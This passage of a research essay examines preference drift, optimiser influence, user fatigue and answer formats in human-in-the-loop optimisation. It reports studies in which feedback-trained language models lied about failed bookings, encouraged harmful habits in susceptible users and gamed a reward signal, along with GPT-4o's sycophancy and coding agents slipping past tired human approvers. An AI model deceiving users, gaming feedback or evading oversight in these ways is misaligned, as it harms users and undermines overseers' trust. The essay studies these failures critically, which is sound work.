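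Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply the same kind of weighting, by time step, when they train language models on people's comparisons. They let the utilities in the Bradley-Terry model change over time and discount older comparisons exponentially. In their tests, this did much better than ordinary training when preferences drifted, and about as well when they did not. However, the drift was artificial. In some tests, the researchers switched from one automatic scoring model to another partway through the data. The tests show that discounting handles a change in preferences, but not how often people's preferences change or what discount rate would suit them.

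Other methods try to limit the damage over a series of comparisons. They belong to the study of duelling bandits, programs that repeatedly pick two options, learn which one wins and try to find the best. Researchers usually measure such a program by its regret, the total amount by which its picks fall short of the best option. *ANACONDA* (2022) points out that regret against a single fixed option loses its meaning when preferences change, because there may be no option that stays good throughout. Dynamic regret instead compares each pick with the best option at that moment.

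*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) models preferences that stay fixed between sudden jumps at unknown times. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, cover both jumps and gradual change. With $K$ options, $T$ comparisons and $S$ jumps, the dynamic regret of their method grows roughly as $\sqrt{SKT}$, so the average loss per comparison shrinks as the search goes on.

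This guarantee is reassuring for a website that collects millions of clicks. For an average field search by the 3D artists, with 16 versions, 25 comparisons and a single jump, $\sqrt{SKT}$ is 20. The regret of one comparison is at most a half, so the total regret cannot exceed 12.5 even with the worst possible program. The guarantee is therefore of no use to an artist in a search of that length.

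### Whether the latest objective should prevail

All these methods favour the most recent objective. Son and colleagues say they treat present preferences as the most important. That is a decision about whose wishes count, which their mathematics could not establish.

1. The person will use the result after the search has ended.
2. A result should satisfy the objective the person has when using it.
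3. The latest objective is the best available guide to that later one, because it is the nearest in time and the person has seen the most by then.
4. So where the latest objective conflicts with an earlier one, the optimiser should follow the latest.

The first premise is not always true. The 3D artists worked on customer projects, and a customer who ordered a light model has not agreed to a heavy one just because the artist came to care more about edges. The second premise is reasonable for a tool that serves one person, though some people deliberately commit themselves in advance, like a shopper who sets a budget before entering the shop.

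Most of the problems come from the third premise. The person knows more at the end of a search, but may also be hurried, annoyed or tired, and the optimiser's proposals may have pushed them towards the new objective. An artist who stops asking for clean edges after eight rounds without any may have learned that clean edges aren't achievable, or may just want to go home and will ask for them again in the morning. Nearness in time is a reason to prefer the new objective only if that objective lasts. When the person's earlier and later answers differ only through random error, the later one deserves no extra weight, and the average of both is a better guide.

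So the latest objective should take precedence when the person has seen what changed and stands by it. The optimiser can check this by, for example, showing X and Y again and noting that the artist preferred Y in round two. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) follows a comparable policy for the checklists that language models use to grade answers. Its revisions come from a model reviewing its own checklist, not from people changing their minds, but it also tests each proposed change before accepting it. For a search of a few rounds, one question to the artist would be enough. If the artist confirms the new goal, the optimiser can immediately drop the comparisons that depended on the old one. In the example of A and B, that leaves eight answers to none.

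## When the optimiser changes what the person wants

Asking the artist to confirm a new objective will reveal a mistake or a passing mood, but not where the objective came from. Suppose the optimiser happens to propose mostly very light models for several rounds, and the artist comes to like them. If asked, the artist will sincerely confirm the new objective. Assumption 3 rules out this kind of change, called induced drift, in which a person's objective changes because of what the optimiser has shown or done.

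Proposals can also change a person's answers without changing what they want. An artist who learns in round two that clean edges are possible at 50,000 polygons may reject a rough version at 60,000 that they would have accepted in round one. They have gained useful information, which a good search should provide. In other cases what the artist wants does change, but only as a side effect of seeing a version that the optimiser showed to learn about a region of the settings. The most troubling cases are those in which designers reward the program for changing what people want, usually without meaning to. This happens when they score the program on people's later ratings and people give higher ratings once they have changed.

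The 3D system had no such incentive, because its formulas treat the latent utility as fixed and don't score a proposal higher for making the artist easier to please. Any influence it had on the artists was unintended.

### Anchors, losses and small gains

Ou and colleagues suggest several psychological effects that could have disturbed the artists' ratings. One is anchoring, the pull of an early impression on later judgements. Artist A said that his ratings depended on what he had seen before, which the researchers take as a sign of anchoring. However, anchoring does not explain his oddest ratings, a 4 and a 1 for two identical heads, because both heads appeared in the same round, after he had seen the same earlier rounds. His habit of giving one version in each round a terrible rating explains them better. An anchor that shifts all four ratings equally also does no harm, since their order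 stays the same.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, could do more damage. Take versions X and Y again (quality 0.9 and 0.6, polygon reduction 0.5 and 0.9). An artist who weighs the two equally prefers Y, by 0.75 to 0.70. Now suppose the artist has already seen a version like X, measures everything against it and counts losses double. X is no change, so it scores 0. Y gains 0.4 in reduction and loses 0.3 in quality, which comes to

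$$0.5\,(0.4-2\times 0.3)=-0.1,$$

so X wins. If the artist had first seen a version like Y, then Y would score 0, X would score −0.25 and Y would win. The accident of what the optimiser showed first decides the comparison.

Artist B told the researchers that after many rounds "it gets frustrating to see the more flawed output" when he had already seen a partly good result. This may be loss aversion, but an artist with a stable objective would also be annoyed to see the models get worse. His remark therefore doesn't show whether the search changed what he wanted.

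The researchers also suggest that there are diminishing returns, with an artist becoming less sensitive to small improvements after seeing several good versions. If the difference in utility between two versions falls from 1 to 0.5, the artist picks the better one 62% of the time instead of 73%, and the optimiser needs about four times as many answers to be as sure which is better. The artist still ranks the versions in the same order, so this is a loss of accuracy rather than induced drift.

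The 2022 study tested none of these effects. Its discussion section offers them as possible explanations for the erratic ratings and for what the artists said in interviews. The abstract makes a stronger claim, listing as a key insight that machine outcomes influence later choices through biases and loss aversion.

A direct and fairly simple test would be to randomly show some artists a good first round and others a poor one, then show everyone the same four versions. If the two groups ranked those four differently, the first round must have influenced them. Repeating the comparison the next day would show whether the influence lasted.

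### Whose judgement counts

If a program's actions can change what a person wants, it is no longer clear what "the best result for the person" means. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a program takes actions, each action changes the state of the world, and a reward function scores every step. To this they add the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates a step, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The world and the person then change together, with probabilities

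$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the program's action. The same step can get different scores $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ from different cognitive states. "Maximise the reward" is therefore an incomplete instruction until someone specifies whose scores to add up.

In one example, an optimiser works with an artist for two rounds. In the first round, it shows the artist either a mixed set of versions or only versions with very few polygons. In the second, it delivers a finished model, which is the only thing scored. If the artist saw the mixed set, their objective develops as it would have without the optimiser, towards a balance between clean edges and few polygons. If they saw only the light versions, they come to love low polygon counts.

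| Who judges the finished model | Clean | Balanced | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| The artist before round one | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| The artist in round two, after the mixed set | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| The artist in round two, after only light versions | 2 | 5 | 10 |

If the earlier self's judgement counts, the optimiser should deliver the clean model, which scores 8 points. If the later self's judgement counts, whatever that self comes to want, the optimiser should show only light versions and then deliver a light model, which scores 10. After a mixed set, it can score at most 8. If the judgement of the self it never influenced counts, it should deliver the balanced model.

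The objection to following the earlier self is that people have good reasons to change what they want. If the client tells the artist after round one that the model will stand far in the background, the optimiser will still deliver the clean version. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Following the earlier self also does not rule out harmful influence. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will be averse to that life once he is living it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

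Judging results by the later self's preferences rewards the optimiser for making people easier to please. The artist's earlier self, who would have given the light model 1 point, doesn't count. The calculation also compares one self's 10 with another self's 8, which makes sense only if both selves use the same scale. A utility that only ranks results has no such scale, but a program trained on star ratings makes the comparison anyway because it treats every 5 as equal.

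Once the artist has seen only light versions, nobody can observe what they would have wanted without the optimiser's influence. Designers would have to estimate it, perhaps from artists who work without the optimiser. Carroll and colleagues add that aiming for those uninfluenced preferences gives up on helping people develop further than they would have on their own. An artist left alone might also have grown careless.

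One compromise comes from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites. He argues that someone whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose the later self gets weight $w$ and the earlier self $1-w$. After a mixed set, the clean model scores $8-4w$ and the balanced one $6+2w$. Showing only light versions and delivering a light model scores $1+9w$. The clean model is best when $w$ is below $1/3$, and the balanced one is best between $1/3$ and $5/7$. Above $5/7$, influencing the artist again gives the highest score. The compromise works for a wide range of weights, but someone has to choose the weight.

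Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule: the optimiser may act only if every self the person could become would find the outcome at least as good as if it had done nothing. Suppose that without the optimiser the artist keeps the original model, which all three selves score 4. Only the balanced model then gets at least 4 from all of them. But if the self who loves light models gave the balanced one 3 instead of 5, no model would pass and the optimiser would have to do nothing. That self would have a veto even though it exists only if the optimiser creates it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including this one, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

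### How far ahead the program looks

Many programs use none of these rules and add up the scores the person gives at each moment. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure converts him and lowers the program's total by 100 points, and each later one raises it by 100. The gains cancel the loss at the second step and exceed it from the third. In general, if changing a person loses $c$ points and then raises each later score by $g$, the change increases the total when more than $c/g$ later steps remain. They prove a version of this for an irreversible change between two reward functions: if the long-run average reward is higher after the change, a program that plans far enough ahead will make it.

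So a program that looks only one step ahead would leave Bob alone. But it would also show people clickbait, which gets an immediate click and makes them trust later recommendations less. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. No horizon is safe in general, because a program with a short horizon ignores delayed harm, while one with a long horizon can benefit from influencing people slowly.

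OpenAI faced this choice in 2025, after an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter its users. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, according to *expanding on sycophancy*. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help if flattery eventually disappoints people, but it would not help with users who come to prefer it.

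### Language models trained on people's reactions

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that tested whether language models learn to manipulate users when trained on their feedback. The researchers started with a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers repeatedly retrained the model on this feedback until the ratings levelled off.

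In one task, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the lies, but the model began to talk users out of the trip, for example by questioning the weather at their destination.

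In another task, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful habits, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of these habits, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving the others sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it.

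Most of these cases did not involve induced drift, because the users who rewarded encouragement already wanted it and those who believed the false booking still wanted to travel. The closest case to induced drift was a task in which users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users tried it, had a good experience and rated the later conversation higher. The researchers had programmed the good experience into the simulation and call this set-up unrealistic. They did not see more harm when they trained over up to ten steps, though they attribute this to unstable training.

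In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a program to predict which of the company's chatbot replies would get a heart from the user, then used its predictions as part of the reward for new versions of the chatbot. In a live test on real users, with at least a million prompts per version, a moderate weight on hearts raised their number by 9.7% and a heavy weight by 28%. Hearts are rare, so even the 28% gain is only about 28 more per 100,000 replies. The model's helpfulness score fell by 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the heavy one.

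Part of what the chatbot had learned was to say goodbye. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the heavy one. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The program was clearly exploiting the signal, but Han and colleagues did not measure whether the users' wishes changed. They could have done so by giving all users the same version after the trial. If those who had used the heart-seeking chatbot then rated the same replies differently from the rest, that would mean the chatbot had changed their standards.

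El and Zou (2025) found mixed evidence on deception in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that would win over simulated audiences, and another model checked the texts for harmful content. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, but often from a low base. One model's sales pitches misrepresented the product 0.91% of the time before training and 1.43% afterwards, a 57% increase. Its social media posts contained disinformation 1.66% of the time before training and up to 4.79% afterwards, but the other model's rate fell from 7.78% to as low as 5.53%.

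El and Zou also asked people to choose between sales pitches a model wrote before and after training, and 56.2% of the 925 choices went to the trained model. Its rate of misrepresentation had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60%, so false claims can't explain most of its advantage. A buyer who believes a false claim about battery life has been misled about the product, but still wants the same battery life as before.

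These three experiments show that training on reactions can produce deception and tricks that nobody asked for, some of which pass the usual tests, but none shows that a program changed what real people want. Ratings alone could not have shown such a change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that shapes what people want looks the same as one that respects their agency. Telling people about the influence may not be enough to protect them. In the focus groups of *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), participants who recognised a chatbot's flattery still felt its pull.

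### Whether a program could avoid all influence

Designers might respond by banning influence altogether. Carroll and colleagues define it by comparison with a program that does nothing. A program that follows policy $\pi$ influences the person if

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

that is, if the person's cognitive state is likely to develop differently over the $H$ steps than it would under the do-nothing policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. Since $\theta$ includes beliefs, merely showing an artist four versions is an influence, because the artist now knows what they look like. A total ban is logically consistent, but it would forbid the loop itself, which exists for people who have to see results before they can judge them.

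A narrower ban would let the optimiser inform people but not change their preferences. This makes sense if the artist has a settled view of how many polygons a dent is worth. But if the artist forms that view while looking at the versions, as Slovic's account suggests, every selection of versions influences it. Even a random selection does, because settings drawn evenly from the nine parameters may produce many more light models than clean ones.

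People also use some programs because they want to be influenced, as with tutoring and therapy. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence on Bob can seem desirable if the same numbers are given a different story. Suppose the program offers piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hates the first lesson but loves all the later ones. Many people would welcome that influence. Because the reward functions are the same in both stories, no rule that uses only those functions can allow the lessons and forbid the conspiracy theories.

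Designers can coherently ban rewarding a program for changing what a person wants. The 3D optimiser already meets this condition, because it updates its estimate of the artist's utility after every round but is not rewarded for changing that utility. It could still influence the artist by accident, and it can check for this by occasionally showing good versions of a kind it has neglected. An artist who saw only light models may go back to choosing clean ones as soon as some appear. But if the change has become permanent, the artist will reject the clean ones and the check will not reveal the change.

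## Fatigue and the cost of each question

Many of the remedies so far require the person to answer more questions, such as repeating an old comparison or confirming a new objective. Under Assumption 4, the twentieth answer is as accurate as the second, so these extra questions do little harm. If people tire, though, each question makes later answers a little less accurate.

Researchers in interactive evolutionary computation have worried about user fatigue for decades. In their systems, a person scores a set of designs and the program breeds the next set from the best ones. A program that scores its own designs can run for thousands of generations, but a person who scores 20 designs in each of 20 generations makes 400 judgements, which takes over an hour at ten seconds each. In his 2001 survey of the field, Hideyuki Takagi treated user fatigue as a central limitation.

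### What fatigue does to answers

Fatigue makes a person's answers noisier or leads them to fall back on a default, such as always clicking the option on the left. It can also make them stop early and accept a result they would have rejected when fresh.

Default answers can do more damage than random ones. Suppose a tired artist clicks the left version half the time without looking, and otherwise picks the better of two versions 73% of the time. If the program places the versions at random, the artist still picks the better one in about 62% of comparisons, so enough answers will identify it. If the program always puts the current favourite on the left, the artist picks a better challenger only about 37% of the time, and the program becomes more likely to choose the worse version as it collects more answers.

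Boredom can produce the same answers as fatigue, but a bored person can still judge well when something catches their attention. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants said failures could "snap" them back into active evaluation. An exhausted person would probably not recover so fast. A break should help an artist who is tired, while switching to a new kind of model should help one who is bored. Loss of sensitivity after many good versions differs from both, because an artist who has it would still reject faulty geometry at once.

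Fatigue within a single search probably caused few of the failures in the 3D field trial, where the average optimised search showed only about 16 versions. It is a more plausible problem in the longest search, which ran for 23 rounds and showed 92 versions.

### When more answers make the estimate worse

Suppose an optimiser estimates how much an artist likes one version by asking repeatedly and averaging the answers. The errors are independent, but the artist tires, so the variance of the $k$-th answer is $1.2^k$. The variance of the average of $n$ answers is then

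$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}1.2^k=\frac{6\,(1.2^n-1)}{n^2}.$$

The error in the optimiser's estimate is 0.36 after 5 answers, falls to a low of 0.31 after 9, and rises to 0.56 after 20. An artist who answers 20 questions works four times as long as one who answers 5, but leaves the optimiser with a worse estimate.

The harm comes from counting every answer equally. If the optimiser weights each answer by the inverse of its variance, the variance of the estimate becomes

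$$\frac{1}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}1.2^{-k}},$$

which falls with every answer. But the sum in the denominator never exceeds 5, so the variance never gets below 0.2. Nine answers already bring it to 0.25, and another eleven only to 0.21. A break is worth far more. If rest restores the artist completely, two sittings of five answers give a variance of 0.18 even with equal weights, which no number of answers in one sitting could match.

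The growth rate in this example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the variance grew by 5% per answer instead of 20%, the best number of equally weighted answers would be about 33, more than the 25 comparisons in an average field search.

Correcting for fatigue also conflicts with correcting for drift. The optimiser should give the most weight to the latest answers if the artist's objective is likely to change, but to the earliest if the artist is likely to tire. In this example, a drift discount of $1/1.2$, or about 0.83, per answer would exactly cancel the fatigue weights and leave a plain average. Repeating a few comparisons late in the search would also help distinguish fatigue from drift, because tired answers should scatter in both directions, whereas a changed objective should shift them consistently in one.

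### Choosing questions that are worth asking

The alternative is to ask fewer questions and choose them better. *An Unverifiable World* traces the theory to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 measured the information in an experiment by how much it reduces uncertainty. If $u$ is the person's unknown latent utility and $y_q$ is their answer to question $q$, the optimiser should ask

$$q^{*}=\arg\max_q\;\mathbb{E}_{y_q}\big[H(u)-H(u\mid y_q)\big].$$

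$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The answer isn't available in advance, so the optimiser averages the reduction in entropy over all possible answers, weighting each by its estimated probability. This average is the expected information gain.

Suppose an artist's favourite is equally likely to be any of eight versions, so there are 3 bits of uncertainty. If the artist answers correctly, asking whether the favourite is among the first four yields 1 bit, while asking whether it is version 1 yields only 0.54 bits. But the broader question requires the artist to compare all eight versions. If they answer it correctly 73% of the time, it yields just 0.16 bits. The narrower question is then the better choice if they answer it correctly 95% of the time, because it yields 0.35 bits.

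The formula handles such errors properly as long as the optimiser predicts them well, but it tends to predict them badly for the questions it ranks highest. For example, it might show the artist a heavy version with clean edges and a light one with rough edges. Its model is uncertain about how the artist weighs edges against polygons, so it predicts a large gap in utility in one direction or the other. If the gap is equally likely to be 3 or −3, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a clear answer and a gain of 0.72 bits. But the artist may not have decided how to weigh them either, in which case the comparison takes a long time and may end in a guess.

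A program can also account for the effort of answering. In 1966 Ronald Howard, another source for *An Unverifiable World*, argued that information is worth only as much as it improves a decision, so a question whose answer could not change the next step is not worth asking. A simple way to apply this in the loop is to divide each question's expected information gain by its expected answering time. By this measure, a question that yields 0.35 bits in 15 seconds is better than one that yields 0.72 bits in a minute.

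Choosing questions carefully may save fewer questions than the theory suggests. The appendix to *LILO* describes simulated searches in which a preferential optimiser asked for two comparisons per round between results it had already produced. After 16 rounds, the best result had an average utility of 0.939, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the program chose comparisons by information gain, and 0.919 when it chose them at random. With information gain, the average had already reached 0.923 by round 14, a saving of about two rounds, or 4 of the 32 comparisons. The simulated answers contained no errors, so the test doesn't cover informative questions that are hard to answer.

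### Six ways to answer

Designers can also change how much a person conveys in each answer. In the online experiment with 360 people that showed how ranking without ties produces more "I don't know" answers, Ou compared six answer formats:

- a slider for rating one result
- a choice between two results, with the option of calling them equal
- four results, each with its own slider
- a ranking of four results without ties
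- a ranking of four results with ties
- a ranking of four results with distances, in which people place each result on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent" and so give both an order and a score

Thirty people used each format to summarise news articles, and another 30 used it to adjust photographs. The optimiser took over from the initial samples in the fifth round. People could stop from then on, and the program stopped them after 20 rounds.

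People took longer over a round with four results than over one with two, but ranking with ties took no more time per result than choosing between a pair. People using the single slider took longer per result than those using either the pair or the four sliders, and they also went through more rounds. This fits the idea that comparing results is easier than scoring one on its own.

Ou found that switching to four sliders or a ranking with ties alone did not significantly improve the optimiser's performance, although rankings should have an advantage when people spend equal time on each result. A choice between two results without ties conveys at most 1 bit, or 0.5 bits per result. A strict ranking of four picks one of 24 possible orders, so it conveys up to 4.6 bits, or about 1.1 per result. Ou suggests that people may have had trouble using the sliders and rankings precisely, and that an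 optimiser designed for rankings might do better.

The ranking with distances did best in Ou's analysis. People's ratings ended higher with it than with either slider format. Ou also reports that the optimiser's estimates of utility were significantly higher with it than with pairs or the other two rankings. His trend lines are less clear. For photographs, they end lower for the ranking with distances (0.59) than for the other three (0.64 to 0.67). Such estimates are hard to compare because the optimiser infers a separate scale from each kind of answer.

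The results for satisfaction are also mixed. For news summaries, average satisfaction was 57 out of 100 with the single slider, 64 with pairs and 74 with the ranking with ties. Ou reports in his results section that the difference between the slider and pairs was not significant, but writes in his discussion that people were significantly more satisfied with pairs. The results section is more convincing, since individual scores varied by about 20 points and a gap of 7 between two groups of 30 could easily be chance.

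Ou recommends comparing pairs when speed matters and the ranking with distances when the program can ask only a few questions. That is sensible, but the experiment did not measure fatigue, because it recorded how long people took and not whether their later answers were less accurate. A person can tire more from one difficult ranking than from several quick choices. Repeating an early question at the end with each format would have allowed a direct comparison.

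### Answers in ordinary language

A sentence can convey more than a ranking. An artist who writes "I don't mind dents on the back, but the front edges must be clean" has judged many versions at once. *LILO* (Language-in-the-Loop Optimization) uses a language model to turn such statements into data for an optimiser.

The language model starts by asking about the person's goals. In each round, the optimiser produces a batch of results and the language model asks questions about them, which the person answers in writing. The language model then takes pairs of results from the whole search and labels which one the person would prefer, based on everything they have written so far. The main tests used two questions and 64 labelled pairs per round. The program fits a Gaussian process to these labels, much as the 3D system does with an artist's ratings, and uses the estimated utilities to choose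 the next batch. Labelling pairs worked better than asking the language model to score each result directly.

On ten test problems, including car design and indoor temperature, one written message per round could do as well as 8 to 16 direct comparisons. The advantage was largest in the early rounds. Methods that used comparisons or scores caught up later, and did better in some longer tests. On three of the problems, the language model's labels were 85% accurate in the first round and more than 90% later.

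But another language model played the person in every test. It never got tired, and its preferences were always clear because it had a description of the utility function and a table with the exact utility of each result. The researchers did not measure whether writing a message takes less effort than making comparisons, and they acknowledge that this is not straightforward to assess. Writing one careful sentence may be harder than clicking eight times. The tests therefore show that a well-informed message can replace many comparisons, but they don't show that it makes the search less tiring.

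The translation could also lose some of what the person meant. Every label must favour one result, so "I can't really compare these two" is recorded as a preference. The language model also has to label pairs that the person's messages don't cover, and it may label them according to what people usually want. An artist with unusual taste would then get a more conventional model than they asked for.

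A misunderstanding would be worse than scattered errors. If 10% of 64 labels are wrong at random, the other 58 or so will mostly outweigh them. But suppose an artist asks for "clean edges", meaning regular ones, and the language model takes it to mean few edges. It will make the same mistake in every pair where the difference matters, and more labels will only reinforce it. The program could guard against this by showing the artist two or three of the model's labels and asking whether they are right. The artist can answer quickly, and a wrong label would expose the misunderstanding early.

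### Approving without looking

Some of the most direct evidence on repeated questions comes from coding agents, which are language-model programs that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Most of the 15 agent systems compared in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask for approval of each command or call. As in human-in-the-loop optimisation, the developer has to judge one proposal after another and the system relies on each answer, although the agents are not searching for the result the developer likes best.

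Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of these prompts. The share had risen to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high acceptance rate alone does not show that people are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were safe. To find out whether they are careless, someone has to insert dangerous commands and count how many people notice.

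Anthropic ran sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each one, changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which the software never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue is one explanation for the drop. Another is that the testers had learned from dozens of harmless prompts that the next would probably be harmless, which even an alert person could reasonably infer. People who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, which would help to rule this out.

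Fatigue cannot be the main reason for the misses, since 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers may be more careful on real projects. Many prompts are also hard to judge, even for a rested developer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

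At these rates, an approval takes the developer's time and attention but gives very little information about whether a command is safe. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and people approve 97% of the safe ones, an approval early in a session lowers the risk that a command is dangerous from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.86 in 1,000. After 50 prompts, an approval lowers it only to about 0.98 in 1,000.

Being careful in general does not seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than others.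 Perhaps they use agents more, and so hear of more incidents and face more prompts. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample does not represent developers in general.

Near-automatic approval also misleads any program that learns from it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that took 50 quick approvals as a preference would learn to propose more of the same and perhaps stop asking. Many users choose not to be asked at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without prompts. An attacker could also exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval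 fatigue.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) proposes treating a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. On this view, a system that asks five times about doubtful actions may be safer than one that asks 300 times about everything, even if the second system flags more dangerous actions. The argument rests on modelling, not on tests with tired people, and somebody still has to decide which actions are doubtful. The paper's reviewers agreed only moderately when they labelled the risk of 125 actions (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

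People seem to engage more with larger questions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference suggests that the same people will say no when a question gives them something to think about, though plans may just contain more to object to.

Anthropic's solution is an automatic check that blocks risky commands and lets the rest run. In the August study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It let 116 through, and the testers had refused only six of those. People who reviewed only a handful of commands might catch more, but the study did not test this. Anthropic sells the agent and has an interest in letting it run for longer, so an independent repeat of the experiment would be valuable. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, the check missed 17%, and Anthropic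 said then that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

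## Satisfaction and the quality of the result

When people approve a command without looking at it, their approval is weak evidence that the command is safe. Someone can also inspect a result carefully, like it, and still misjudge its quality. Assumption 5, that satisfaction tracks quality, rules out this second case.

### Being satisfied and having a good result

Suppose an artist accepts a simplified 3D model of a wheel. The artist is satisfied if the wheel meets the standard they had in mind. The wheel is good if it serves its purpose, for example if a game can draw it quickly and players see no dents. The optimiser's utility model fits well if it correctly predicts which of two versions this artist would pick. Any of these can be true without the others. An artist who never turns the wheel round can be satisfied even if the geometry on the back is faulty, and an optimiser that predicts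 this artist's choices perfectly will keep proposing such wheels. Another artist may be unhappy with a wheel that serves its purpose very well.

Satisfaction also depends on how a person searches. In the 1950s Herbert Simon described satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. A maximiser wants the best option. Suppose an artist would score three successive versions 6, 7 and 9 out of 10, and 7 is good enough. A satisficer takes the second version and never sees the third. A maximiser sees the 9 but may still wonder whether there is a 10. So the person with the better result can easily be less satisfied. *Doing better but feeling worse*, a 2006 study, found this pattern among job seekers.

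### Novices and experienced users

In *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023) expected people with more expertise to get better results from an optimiser and to be more satisfied with them. They recruited 91 people online from 13 countries and analysed data from 60, leaving out those who gave inconsistent personal details or rushed through the rounds. Twenty people summarised news articles, 20 adjusted the colours of photographs and 20 simplified 3D models.

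Each person worked on three items. In every round they sorted four versions on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent". As in the experiment on answer formats, the first four rounds used quasi-random samples, the optimiser took over in the fifth, and people could then stop when they were satisfied or carry on up to round 20.

The researchers measured expertise by combining how people rated their own skill (or their English, for the summaries), their work experience and how recently they had done such work. They divided each group of 20 into novices, intermediates and experienced users, with six or seven people in each. These labels are relative, as nobody in the photo or 3D groups called themselves an expert and nobody in the 3D group had more than a year's work experience. Both artists in the earlier field trial had far more experience.

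Satisfaction fell as expertise rose (F(2,51) = 7.56, p = .001). Expertise accounted for about 23% of the variation in satisfaction between people doing the same task, and the pattern did not differ detectably between tasks.

The researchers also computed five measures of the results in each task. For the summaries, these were the length and four standard scores of overlap with a reference text. For the 3D models, they included the share of polygons removed, the similarity of the rendered images and the distance between the old and new surfaces. They report a difference between novices and experienced users on only one of the 15 measures. They conclude that novices can reach expert-level quality with an optimiser's help, and are happier with the results.

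### How strong the evidence is

The finding about satisfaction is the stronger half of that conclusion, though the researchers' measure of satisfaction may exaggerate it. They averaged the answers to four questions, one of which asked whether people thought they could make a better version themselves. Assuming a "yes" lowered the score, experienced users would score lower even if they liked the result just as much, because more of them really could do better.

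The finding about quality is much weaker. Two groups of seven people must differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, a very large gap, for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having three items per person helps a little. The satisfaction test pooled all 60 people, whereas each quality test covered only the 20 who did that task, so the study was much better able to detect a difference in satisfaction than in quality.

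Some of the null results are informative. The novices' summaries averaged about 53 words, and the 95% confidence interval for the experienced users runs from 2.5 words shorter to 2.1 words longer, which rules out a large difference in length. The photo measures record how far brightness, contrast and colour moved from the original. They do not measure quality, because a brighter photo may be better or worse.

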